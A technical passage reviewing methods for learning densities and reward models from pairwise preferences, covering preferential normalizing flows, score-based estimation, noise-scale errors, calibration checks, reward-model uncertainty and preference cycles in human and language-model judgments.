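The proof is that matching every preference probability requires $r(x) - r(x')$ to equal $\log p^*(x) - \log p^*(x')$ for every pair, so $r$ and $\log p^*$ differ only by a constant. That constant is the arbitrary zero point of the utilities, and requiring the density to integrate to 1 fixes it. In a test on the interval from −10 to 10, the true density had a narrow peak at −2.5 and a wide one at 2.5. A small network trained on 32,768 simulated comparisons recovered both peaks.

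A developer could therefore skip the separate reward model and use a language model's own log-probability as the reward. With unlimited data, the language model $\pi$ would converge to $p^*$. Direct preference optimisation instead uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{pre}})$ as the reward, where $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before this training. If annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is

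$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{pre}}(x)\, p^*(x)^{1/\beta}.$$

But annotators might instead judge only how far an answer improves on what $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ would write. If their choices follow the training formula, with $p^*$ in place of $\pi$, the same procedure gives $\pi = p^*$. Both assumptions can produce the same choices, so we can't tell from comparisons which density the annotator has. The density is a useful description of the reward function, but the data don't show that people represent one mentally.

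For text, the simplest version is also implausible. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), which makes long sentences very improbable. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its density to simulate an annotator. The simulated annotator preferred short sentences to long ones 97 per cent of the time, although the model almost never generates short ones. Dividing each log-probability by the sentence's length reduced this to 5 per cent. Their second theorem covers such changes by allowing any utility of the form $f(x)\log p(x) + g(x)$ with $f$ positive, provided the fitted model uses the same $f$ and $g$ as the annotator.

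### Lukewarm coffee

The result also assumes a single annotator. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two people who judge coffees served at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and gives 40 per cent of the answers, and the other likes hot coffee and gives the rest. Their densities are the two peaks from the earlier test, with iced coffee at −2.5, lukewarm coffee at 0 and hot coffee at 2.5.

Lukewarm coffee beats iced coffee 60 per cent of the time, because the hot-coffee drinker dislikes it less than iced. It beats hot coffee 43 per cent of the time, because the iced-coffee drinker dislikes it less than hot. A single person whose density had peaks at both iced and hot would choose lukewarm only 2 per cent of the time over iced and 4 per cent over hot. A model that assumes one annotator fits the 60 per cent by making the density at lukewarm 1.5 times the density at iced, and it ends up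 serving lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes.

The same thing happened with text when one simulated annotator liked short sentences and another liked long ones. The trained language model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. It learned the two lengths correctly when a single annotator liked both. Fitting a mixture of two annotators solved the coffee problem without a record of who gave which answer, but it failed on the sentences.

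### A flow with exponential noise

*Preferential Normalizing Flows*, by Mikkola and colleagues, uses a normalizing flow to learn an expert's density over $d$-dimensional vectors. The flow maps a normally distributed vector $z$ to an item $x = T(z)$. The density at $x$ is the normal density at $T^{-1}(x)$, multiplied by the factor by which $T^{-1}$ scales volume at $x$. The density therefore integrates to 1, and its logarithm can be computed at any point.

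The expert sees $k$ candidates, adds exponential noise to each log-density and picks the highest total. With noise of scale 1, the probability of choosing $x$ is

$$P = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-(l+1)m}}{l+1}\, S_l .$$

Here $m$ is the amount by which the best rival's log-density exceeds that of $x$, or zero if $x$ is the best. To get $S_l$, compute $-p(x_j)/p(x)$ for each rival $x_j$ and add up all products of $l$ different ones, with $S_0 = 1$. For a pair, only two terms remain:

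$$P = e^{-m} - \tfrac12 e^{-2m}\,\frac{p(x')}{p(x)} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{p(x')}{2p(x)} & \text{if } p(x) \ge p(x'),\\[2mm] \dfrac{p(x)}{2p(x')} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the Laplace link from earlier, written in terms of densities. An item with four times the density of its rival wins with probability 0.875.

For a full ranking, Mikkola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of successive choices, as in the Plackett-Luce model. With exponential noise, this product is the exact probability of the ranking only if the expert draws new noise for each choice.

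### The density of chosen items

The integral comes back when we ask where the chosen items lie. If both candidates in a pair come independently from a sampling density $\lambda$, the chosen item has density

$$p_w(x) = 2\lambda(x)\int F\big(\log p(x) - \log p(x')\big)\,\lambda(x')\,dx'.$$

The integral is the probability that $x$ beats a random rival, and the factor of 2 arises because either candidate can be the winner. (The formula in *Preferential Normalizing Flows* omits the logarithms.)

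Chosen items are much more spread out than the expert's density. Suppose candidates are drawn uniformly, and the expert's density is nine times as high in one tenth of the space as in the rest. With logistic noise, an item from the dense part is chosen over one from the sparse part with probability 0.9, and over another from the dense part with probability 0.5. On average it is chosen with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, while an item from the sparse part is chosen with probability 0.46. The density of chosen items is therefore only 1.9 times as high in the dense part as in the sparse part.

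Offering more candidates brings the density of winners closer to $p$. The winner of a very large set must have a very high total of $\log p(x)$ and noise, and exponential noise lifts an item's total above a high level $c$ with probability $e^{-(c-\log p(x))}$, which is proportional to $p(x)$. If candidates are uniform and the noise scale is 1, the winner therefore becomes a random draw from $p$ as the number of candidates goes to infinity. In Mikkola and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where $p$ is a standard normal density cut off at −5 and 5, the density of winners is close to $p$ with ten candidates. With two, it looks like $p^{1/5}$, which is about as wide as a normal density with a standard deviation of 2.2.

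### Collapsing and drifting mass

Maximum likelihood often fails badly in one of two ways when there are few rankings. The flow either concentrates nearly all its probability on a few points or shifts probability to regions far from any item the expert judged.

The likelihood does not prevent this drift because it depends only on ratios of densities at the compared items. Dividing the density at all of these items by 1,000 leaves the likelihood unchanged, and the flow can then put the missing 99.9 per cent of the probability anywhere else.

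Mikkola and colleagues counter both failures with a prior that adds the log-density of every winner to the objective:

$$\sum_{\text{rankings}} \log P(\text{ranking}) \;+\; \sum_{\text{winners}} \log p(x).$$

The second sum is the usual log-likelihood for fitting a density to samples, as if each winner were a draw from $p$. It penalises drifting because it depends on the absolute density at the winners. It also penalises a flow that concentrates on a few winners and gives the others little density. The sum could still grow without limit if the flow placed ever narrower spikes at every winner, but the theory excludes this by assuming that the log-density is bounded.

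The drawback is bias, because winners chosen from a few candidates are more spread out than $p$. More data do not remove the bias, since every new ranking also adds a term to the prior. With rankings of five items from a crescent-shaped density in two dimensions, the error was 0.18 after 50 rankings and 0.17 after 100, but 0.23 after 1,000. Mikkola and colleagues attribute the increase to the prior, and the crescent in their plots has the right shape but is too wide. Reducing the prior's weight as data accumulate would be a natural remedy.

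### How accurate the flow is

The main experiments used $100d$ simulated rankings of five items each. The table compares the flow to a normal density that has independent coordinates and was trained on the same objective. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn the fitted density into the true one. The marginal error compares the densities of single coordinates and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

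| True density | Dimensions | Rankings | Distance, normal | Distance, flow | Marginal error, normal | Marginal error, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent | 2 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Correlated normal | 6 | 600 | 1.74 | 1.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Two crossed normals | 10 | 1,000 | 7.31 | 2.60 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Two crossed normals | 20 | 2,000 | 11.07 | 4.55 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Funnel | 10 | 1,000 | 5.13 | 3.92 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

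The baseline is weak because it cannot represent correlation. A normal density with a full covariance matrix would have been the right family for the second row. Drawing a third of the candidates from a normal density centred on the true mean also made the task easier, since a real questioner would not know that mean.

Pairs are much less informative than rankings, partly because a ranking of five items gives the order of ten pairs. With 100 questions about the crescent, the distance was 0.70 for pairs, 0.17 for rankings of five and 0.11 for rankings of ten.

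Mikkola and colleagues also gave a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, 220 sets of five invented Californian districts, each described by eight features, and asked it to rank the districts in each set by how likely they were. The true density behind the model's rankings is unknown, so they compared the fitted density with census data. The prior was essential with so little data. The fitted average number of rooms per household was 6.3 with the prior and 125 without it, and the census average is 5.4. These figures assume that the labels of the two fits are swapped in the paper's table, as they appear to be.

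### Correcting the gradient instead

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, replace the rough resemblance between $p$ and the density of winners with an exact relation involving the *score*. The score is the gradient of a log-density, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest.

Their proof is a long calculation, but the main idea fits in two lines. With uniform candidates, $p_w(x)$ depends on $x$ only through $\log p(x)$. The chain rule then gives

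$$\nabla \log p(x) = \tau(x)\,\nabla\log p_w(x), \qquad \tau(x) = \frac{\int F(\log p(x)-\log p(x'))\,dx'}{\int F'(\log p(x)-\log p(x'))\,dx'}.$$

The two gradients point the same way, and the ratio of their lengths is $\tau$, which the paper calls the tempering field. The paper proves this for logistic and exponential noise but does not claim a closed form for Thurstone's model. The argument above works for any smooth link, including the probit, where $F'$ is a normal density.

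For logistic noise of scale $s$, $\tau(x)$ is $s$ times the average of $P$ divided by the average of $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that $x$ beats a given rival and both averages are over uniformly chosen rivals. In the example with one dense tenth and $s = 1$, $\tau(x)$ is 0.86/0.106 = 8.1 in the dense part and 0.46/0.234 = 2.0 elsewhere. The correction must be larger in the dense part because an item there already wins most of its comparisons, so a further rise in its density barely changes how often people choose it.

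The method has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on the pairs of winners and losers, hiding the loser half the time. This network learns the score of $p_w$ by removing noise that the training procedure adds to the data.
2. Train an ordinary Bradley-Terry network on the same comparisons to estimate the ratios $p(x')/p(x)$.
3. Draw $2{,}000d$ items from the diffusion model and weight each by $1/p_w$, so that the weighted sums approximate integrals over uniform rivals. Their ratio is a biased but consistent estimate of $\tau(x)$.
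4. Generate items from $p$ with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step along $\tau(x)\nabla\log p_w(x)$ and adds random noise.

If the candidates are not uniformly distributed, a change of coordinates makes them uniform, but this requires knowing $\lambda$. The last step is also approximate, because the relation between the scores is exact only for data without added noise.

The Bradley-Terry network in step 2 already estimates $\log p$ up to a constant, so a much simpler method would be to run Langevin dynamics directly on the network's gradient. The reported comparisons do not include this obvious baseline.

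### Results against the flow

The experiments used $1{,}000d$ simulated pairwise comparisons. The table gives Wasserstein distances for the flow and for two versions of the score-based method, one of which replaces $\tau(x)$ with its best constant value.

| True density | Dimensions | Flow | Constant factor | Varying factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent | 2 | 1.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Two crescents | 2 | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
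| Ring | 2 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Correlated normal | 4 | 6.12 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| Four normals | 4 | 3.75 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| Two crossed normals | 6 | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.28 |
| Four normals | 10 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Correlated normal | 16 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The score-based method performs best in every row, but a constant factor is enough for most of the gain. In ten dimensions, the constant factor does better than the varying one, whose marginal error of 0.26 is also higher than the flow's 0.19. Mikkola and colleagues attribute such errors to overestimates of $\tau$, which make the fitted density too narrow.

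These conditions suit the flow badly because its prior does most harm when the expert chooses from only two candidates and there are many comparisons. On the same crescent, the flow's distance was 0.70 with 100 comparisons in the earlier paper and 1.37 with 2,000 here, although part of the difference may come from how the candidates were chosen. With 220 pairwise comparisons from Claude 3 Haiku, the two methods gave almost the same average number of rooms, 6.66 and 6.68.

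The flow also generates items far faster, since each item takes one pass through the network. The score-based method took about 1.2 seconds per item in 16 dimensions, or 13 hours for the whole sample.

### What a wrong noise level does

Both methods require the modeller to supply the noise scale, which divides every utility difference. If the true scale is $s$ and the modeller assumes $\hat s$, the best-fitting density is

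$$\hat p(x) \propto p(x)^{\hat s/s}.$$

The example uses three items with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and unlimited comparisons with logistic noise. The last column shows the effect of the same mistake on a normal density whose true standard deviation is 1.

| Assumed noise scale | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Standard deviation of the normal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true scale | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
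| Correct | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Twice the true scale | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Assuming too much noise sharpens the density, because the model needs larger differences in log-density to explain the same win rates, and assuming too little flattens it. All three rows give item 1 a two-in-three chance of beating item 2, so no comparison can reveal the mistake. The effect is greatest in the tails. The true normal density puts 4.6 per cent of its probability more than 2 from the centre, while the flattened density puts 15.7 per cent there and the sharpened one 0.5 per cent.

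Mikkola and colleagues report that the score-based method is fairly robust to this mistake. They assumed logistic noise with a scale of 0.78 throughout and varied the true scale. On the crescent, the distance was 0.37 when the true scale was also 0.78, 0.60 when it was 5, and 0.36 when it was 0.1. The last result is surprising, because the formula gives an exponent of 7.8, which would shrink the standard deviation of a normal density by nearly two thirds. Less noisy answers do carry more information about the density's shape, but the method also penalises large network weights and caps $\tau$, which both limit how sharp the fitted density can be. Mikkola and colleagues warn that the weight penalty, like the assumed noise, can push $\tau$ too high or too low. The apparent robustness may therefore depend on those settings.

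Knowing how many times more likely one item is than another would fix the scale. For example, if item 1 is exactly twice as likely as item 2, and the expert prefers it two times out of three, then $\log 2 / s = \log 2$, so the scale $s$ must be 1. An expert on housing can supply such a ratio, because some districts really are twice as common as others. For a reward model, no such frequency exists, so the developer has to choose how sharp the density should be, which in direct preference optimisation means choosing $\beta$.

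## Checking a fitted model

The first checks use simulated data, extra draws and quadrature to test whether the program computes what it should. They come first because a coding error or a shortage of draws can easily look like a fact about people. The remaining checks test whether the model describes people's choices, by examining calibration, comparing link functions and looking for cycles.

### Recovering known utilities

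An analyst can test the fitting procedure by choosing means and spreads, generating comparisons from them, and fitting the model to those comparisons. The simulation should use the same pairs as the real data and the same number of comparisons for each, because a fit that works with 50 comparisons per pair may fail with one. For a reward model, a developer can treat one trained network as the truth, relabel the real pairs with choices drawn from it, and train a fresh network on the new labels.

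A single simulated data set is not enough to detect bias, since its estimates will differ from the true values by chance. Suppose fits to 20 simulated data sets give estimates of A's mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their average has a standard error of 0.3/√20, or about 0.07, so an average 0.2 above the true value is evidence of bias.

The pattern of errors often reveals the cause. If every utility is too large by the same factor, the simulator and the fit probably use different noise scales. If the means are right but the spreads are near zero, the fit probably used too few draws. If the means and spreads are both wrong but the preference probabilities are right, the program may be working correctly, because different combinations of means and spreads can give the same probabilities. Simulating people who agree about everything is also useful, because it shows how large a spread the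 fit gives when the true spread is zero.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran this check on a mixture of Bradley-Terry types before fitting the mixture to language models' choices. The fit recovered up to four types well but did worse with five. In two of the later fits to real choices, the effective number of types, which weights each type by its share, was almost five, so those two fits are the least trustworthy.

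### More draws and new seeds

Refitting with twice as many draws roughly halves the logarithm bias, so the change in an estimate is about as large as the bias that remains. In the earlier example with two reference items, 10 draws give a variance of about 3.54 for A and 20 give 3.77. Adding the change of 0.23 to the second figure gives 4.0, the true value. This extrapolation works only if the change is larger than the random variation between fits.

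Repeating the fit with several random seeds measures that variation. If the spreads change by more than about a tenth of their standard errors, the draws are still affecting the result. For a neural network, the seed usually also sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the first repeats should change only the seed for the draws. If the spreads are stable across those repeats but change with the starting weights, while the held-out loss barely changes, the comparisons don't determine the spreads and more draws won't help.

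### Quadrature on a few pairs

One check uses about ten pairs, including some with wide densities and some where the less likely item won. It compares the sampled estimate of each preference probability with the value computed by the trapezoidal rule. Most of the sampled estimates should lie within two standard errors of the trapezoidal values, with errors in both directions.

Errors that are all in the same direction suggest a bug. A common one is using a variance where the formula needs a standard deviation. For A and B with logistic noise, this gives 0.59 instead of 0.65. With 1,000 draws, sampling error would rarely exceed 0.02, so the check would reveal the mistake. The quadrature code also needs a test, and it can be checked against Pirjol's exact values.

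### Calibration

The remaining checks need comparisons that were not used to fit the model. It is best to hold out every judgment of a pair, or all the answers to a prompt. Otherwise a flexible model can do well by memorizing how other people judged the same pair.

*Log loss* is the average of $-\log P$ over the held-out comparisons, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. Lower is better, and giving every choice a probability of 1/2 yields $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

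*Calibration error* measures whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among pairs predicted at 70 per cent, about 70 per cent should go that way. To compute it, sort the $n$ predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed win rate:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{observed}_m - \text{predicted}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of comparisons in bin $m$. Which item comes first in a comparison is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* counts each comparison twice, once in each order. Recording the probability that the model's favourite wins gives the same result, and the table does this for 1,000 invented comparisons.

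| Predicted probability for the favourite | Comparisons | Favourite won | Observed rate | Gap | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 300 | 162 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.690 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 256 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.662 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.545 |
| All | 1,000 | 658 | | 0.057 | 0.635 |

The calibration error is 0.057. With this many comparisons, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.018, because observed rates vary by chance. The gaps between predicted and observed rates are larger than that and grow with the model's confidence, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

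Multiplying every score difference by 0.64 would lower the predictions to 0.53, 0.63 and 0.80, the calibration error to below 0.01, and the log loss to 0.619. In practice, the factor should come from a separate set of comparisons. Widening the utility densities could have much the same effect, so overconfidence alone does not show that the spreads are too small.

Calibration error can't replace log loss. A model that predicts one half for every pair is perfectly calibrated and useless.

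### Why accuracy is a weak test of a distribution

Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the item the model rated more likely to win did win. It depends only on whether each prediction is above or below one half, so a prediction of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99 would. In the table, accuracy is 65.8 per cent both before and after the correction. PURM's small lead in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about its spreads.

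Even an ordinary utility function can predict choices well and still be wrong. Ge and colleagues study utilities that are weighted sums of an item's features. If people answer without noise, a modest number of randomly chosen comparisons is enough to predict new ones. But for many distributions of pairs, a modest number is not enough to recover the weights. The modeller can learn the weights by choosing which pairs to ask about.

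A better test of the spreads compares held-out pairs that have similar differences in mean but different spreads. Suppose the mean difference is 2. With logistic noise, the favourite (the item with the higher mean) should win 84 per cent of the time if the variance of the difference is 1, and 73 per cent if it is 8. About 200 comparisons in each group would be enough to detect this gap. If favourites win equally often in both groups, the learned spreads have no predictive value. If favourites win less often in the group with larger spreads, the spreads contain information, but the result doesn't determine their absolute size.

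### What RewardUQ compared

*RewardUQ* tests reward models that give each answer a score and an interval around it. The intervals represent the model's uncertainty due to limited training data, so the study leaves out models of label noise such as PURM. It compares four methods:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks, which all read the same fixed language model's representation of an answer.
- An ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer of the language model.
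- Dropout, which scores an answer 20 times with different parts of the representation switched off. The scores come from a language model trained with direct preference optimisation.
- A Bayesian linear layer, which approximates the uncertainty in the last layer's weights by a normal distribution.

The training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, a Skywork set with 77,000, and a Tulu 3 set with 273,000. All the tests used RewardBench. The base models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and some were Skywork models already trained extensively as reward models.

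Besides accuracy and calibration error, the study counts how often a model is confident, meaning that the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. It then combines confidence and accuracy into one ranking score. If $a$ is the accuracy, $c_T$ the share of all pairs that the model ranks confidently and correctly, and $c_F$ the share it ranks confidently but wrongly, the score is

$$\frac{c_T}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{c_F}{(1-a) + 0.2a}.$$

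A model with 75 per cent accuracy, for which 40 per cent of its predictions are confident and correct and 5 per cent are confident and wrong, scores 0.40/0.80 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.375.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks after training on UltraFeedback. The base model mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork reward model helped most with the two methods that leave the language model fixed. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Calibration error was mostly below 0.1 for all four methods.

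The ranking score partly explains why the base model mattered so much. A model with zero-width intervals is confident about every pair and contains no information about its own uncertainty, yet it would score 0.31 with 75 per cent accuracy and 0.62 with 90 per cent. A more accurate base model can therefore score much higher without estimating uncertainty any better. The score also depends on how wide the experimenters make the intervals. They used two standard deviations on each side for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian layer. I take the study as good evidence for starting from a strong reward model, but weak evidence about which method measures uncertainty best.

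### Comparing link functions

To compare candidate links, we fit the model with each one and compute its log loss on the same held-out comparisons. Differences between links are small, so we take the difference in log loss on each comparison before computing the average and standard error. This removes the variation that all the links share.

A few held-out labels can decide whether the probit or the logistic scores better. One label that contradicts a fitted difference of 10 adds 10 nats more to the probit's loss than to the logistic's. Over 10,000 held-out comparisons, that changes the average by 0.001 nats, which can easily exceed the difference from all the other labels. Repeating the model comparison without the ten most surprising labels is a useful check. If the better-scoring model changes, the data contain careless answers, and the random-answer term is worth trying.

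Different link functions often fit the data about equally well. The logistic is then a sensible default, but conclusions that depend on the choice of link, such as the probability of a rare upset, are unreliable.

### Cycles

Suppose three readers rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a *cycle* even though each reader's preferences are consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three answers the same utility, so it predicts a probability of one half for each majority preference, when the true rate is two thirds.

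*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can rank the majority's preferred answer higher in every pair exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. This holds for any link function, so if there is a cycle, no other scoring rule can match the majority on every pair.

A single person can also have cyclic preferences, for example by judging each pair on whichever quality differs most between the two answers. This could produce the same majority percentages as before. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by having each reader judge all three pairs several times. Each reader's own choices will fit a ranking if the cycle comes from combining different readers' votes, while the same reader will repeat the cycle if it comes from individual preferences.

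If choices are noisy, one observed cycle is weak evidence against a single score. Three equally good answers with one random label per pair produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Even in the earlier example, where the fitted probabilities were 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82, single labels would form a cycle one time in six. But if a judge always makes the same choice when shown the same pair, one cycle is enough to rule out any single score.

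Independent utility densities can also produce cycles. Suppose A's utility is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. The categorical version of distributional preference learning could therefore represent this cycle. Normal densities cannot produce cycles, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

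### Testing for cycles in language models' choices

A more sensitive test uses *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every model with one utility per item and a shared link function meets this condition. Unequal spreads can violate it without producing a cycle. Suppose the means are 2, 1 and 0, A has a spread of 3, B and C have spreads of 0.5, and there is no response noise. Then A beats B with probability 0.63 and B beats C with probability 0.92, but A beats C with probability 0.74. A failed test therefore rules out models with one utility per item and equal noise, but not a Thurstone model with unequal spreads.

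Chawla and colleagues applied this test to seven open-weight language models. Each model repeatedly compared every pair of items within four sets of 50: jokes, people whom a self-driving car might hit, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. The test measures how far win rates fall short of the condition on average. It then simulates 1,000 data sets in which each preference probability is some increasing function of the gap between the two items' average win rates, and checks whether the real shortfall is larger than the simulated ones.

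Observed intransitivity was larger than simulated intransitivity in nearly every case, even when the prompt wording and option order were fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car. One model, gpt-oss-20b, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The simulation uses gaps in average win rate to approximate gaps in utility, so the claim that no single ordering with equal noise could explain the results is slightly too strong.

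Chawla and colleagues explain the failures with a mixture, in which the language model picks one of several rankings for each answer. On held-out pairs, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. But for eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking, even though the test had rejected a single ranking for all eight. Something else must explain those failures. One candidate is correlated noise, which the mixture cannot distinguish from multiple rankings. On human choices about the self-driving car, the mixture found three types. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, protected doctors and executives.

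Other studies count inconsistent triples directly. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) counts one whenever a model judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found inconsistencies in all four of its scenarios with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and more with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The inconsistencies were generally more common when the competing models were close in quality. Noise would produce the same pattern, because it reverses close comparisons most easily, so these counts need to be compared with a simulated baseline like the one in Chawla and colleagues' test.

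### Models without a single utility

The most direct alternative is a network that reads both answers together and outputs a preference probability. It can represent any cycle, but ranking 16 answers takes 120 evaluations instead of 16, and no answer has a score of its own.

The General Preference Model avoids most of that cost by giving each answer a vector. In two dimensions, the probability that A beats B is

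$$\sigma(a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1),$$

where $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$ are the two vectors. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, as it should. Three vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 0.70.

However, no fourth vector can beat all three, because the three would have to lie within the same half-turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that more dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which no answer can beat every member. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score difference $r_A - r_B$ inside the logistic function, so an answer with a high enough score can beat everything in the cycle.

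The gain in practice is small. On RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues report an improvement of 1.23 per cent for a model with 2 billion parameters. They emphasise its performance on questions with tied answers, but a single utility can represent ties, unlike cycles. The improvement may therefore come from the extra flexibility rather than from cyclic preferences in the data.

Dropping the single utility also removes the quantity that reinforcement learning normally maximises. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual replacement, a game between two policies in which each does better when its answer is preferred to the other's. The target is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing only its own answers. For the three-answer cycle, that means giving each answer a third of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that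 the game can be learned efficiently in theory, with a total shortfall that grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it does for Bradley-Terry. But a developer can no longer say how good one answer is, take its low quantile or add up its value across users. If the cycles are few and weak, it is usually better to keep the scores and accept some wrong predictions.

### Symptoms and next steps

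| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads near zero on data simulated with wide spreads | Too few draws | Use quadrature, antithetic pairs or more draws |
| Spreads move when only the seed for the draws changes | The fit depends on particular draws | Use more draws, or fresh ones at each step |
| Spreads move with the starting weights but held-out loss does not | Means and spreads trade off | Rely on preference probabilities, or collect grades as well |
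| Sampled probabilities differ from quadrature in one direction | Coding error | Test both programs on a case with an exact answer |
| One item's utility keeps growing | The item is undefeated | Add a penalty or collect more comparisons |
| Favourites win less often than predicted | Overfitting | Stop training earlier, or rescale on separate data |
| Favourites win equally often in narrow and wide pairs with similar mean differences | The spreads have no predictive value | Use a model without spreads |
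| The best link changes when a few labels are removed | Careless answers | Add the random-answer term |
| The majority has a cycle but individuals are consistent | Several types of people | Record who made each choice and fit types or personal tastes |
| The same person repeats a cycle | Judgements depend on the pair | Try a pairwise or hybrid model |
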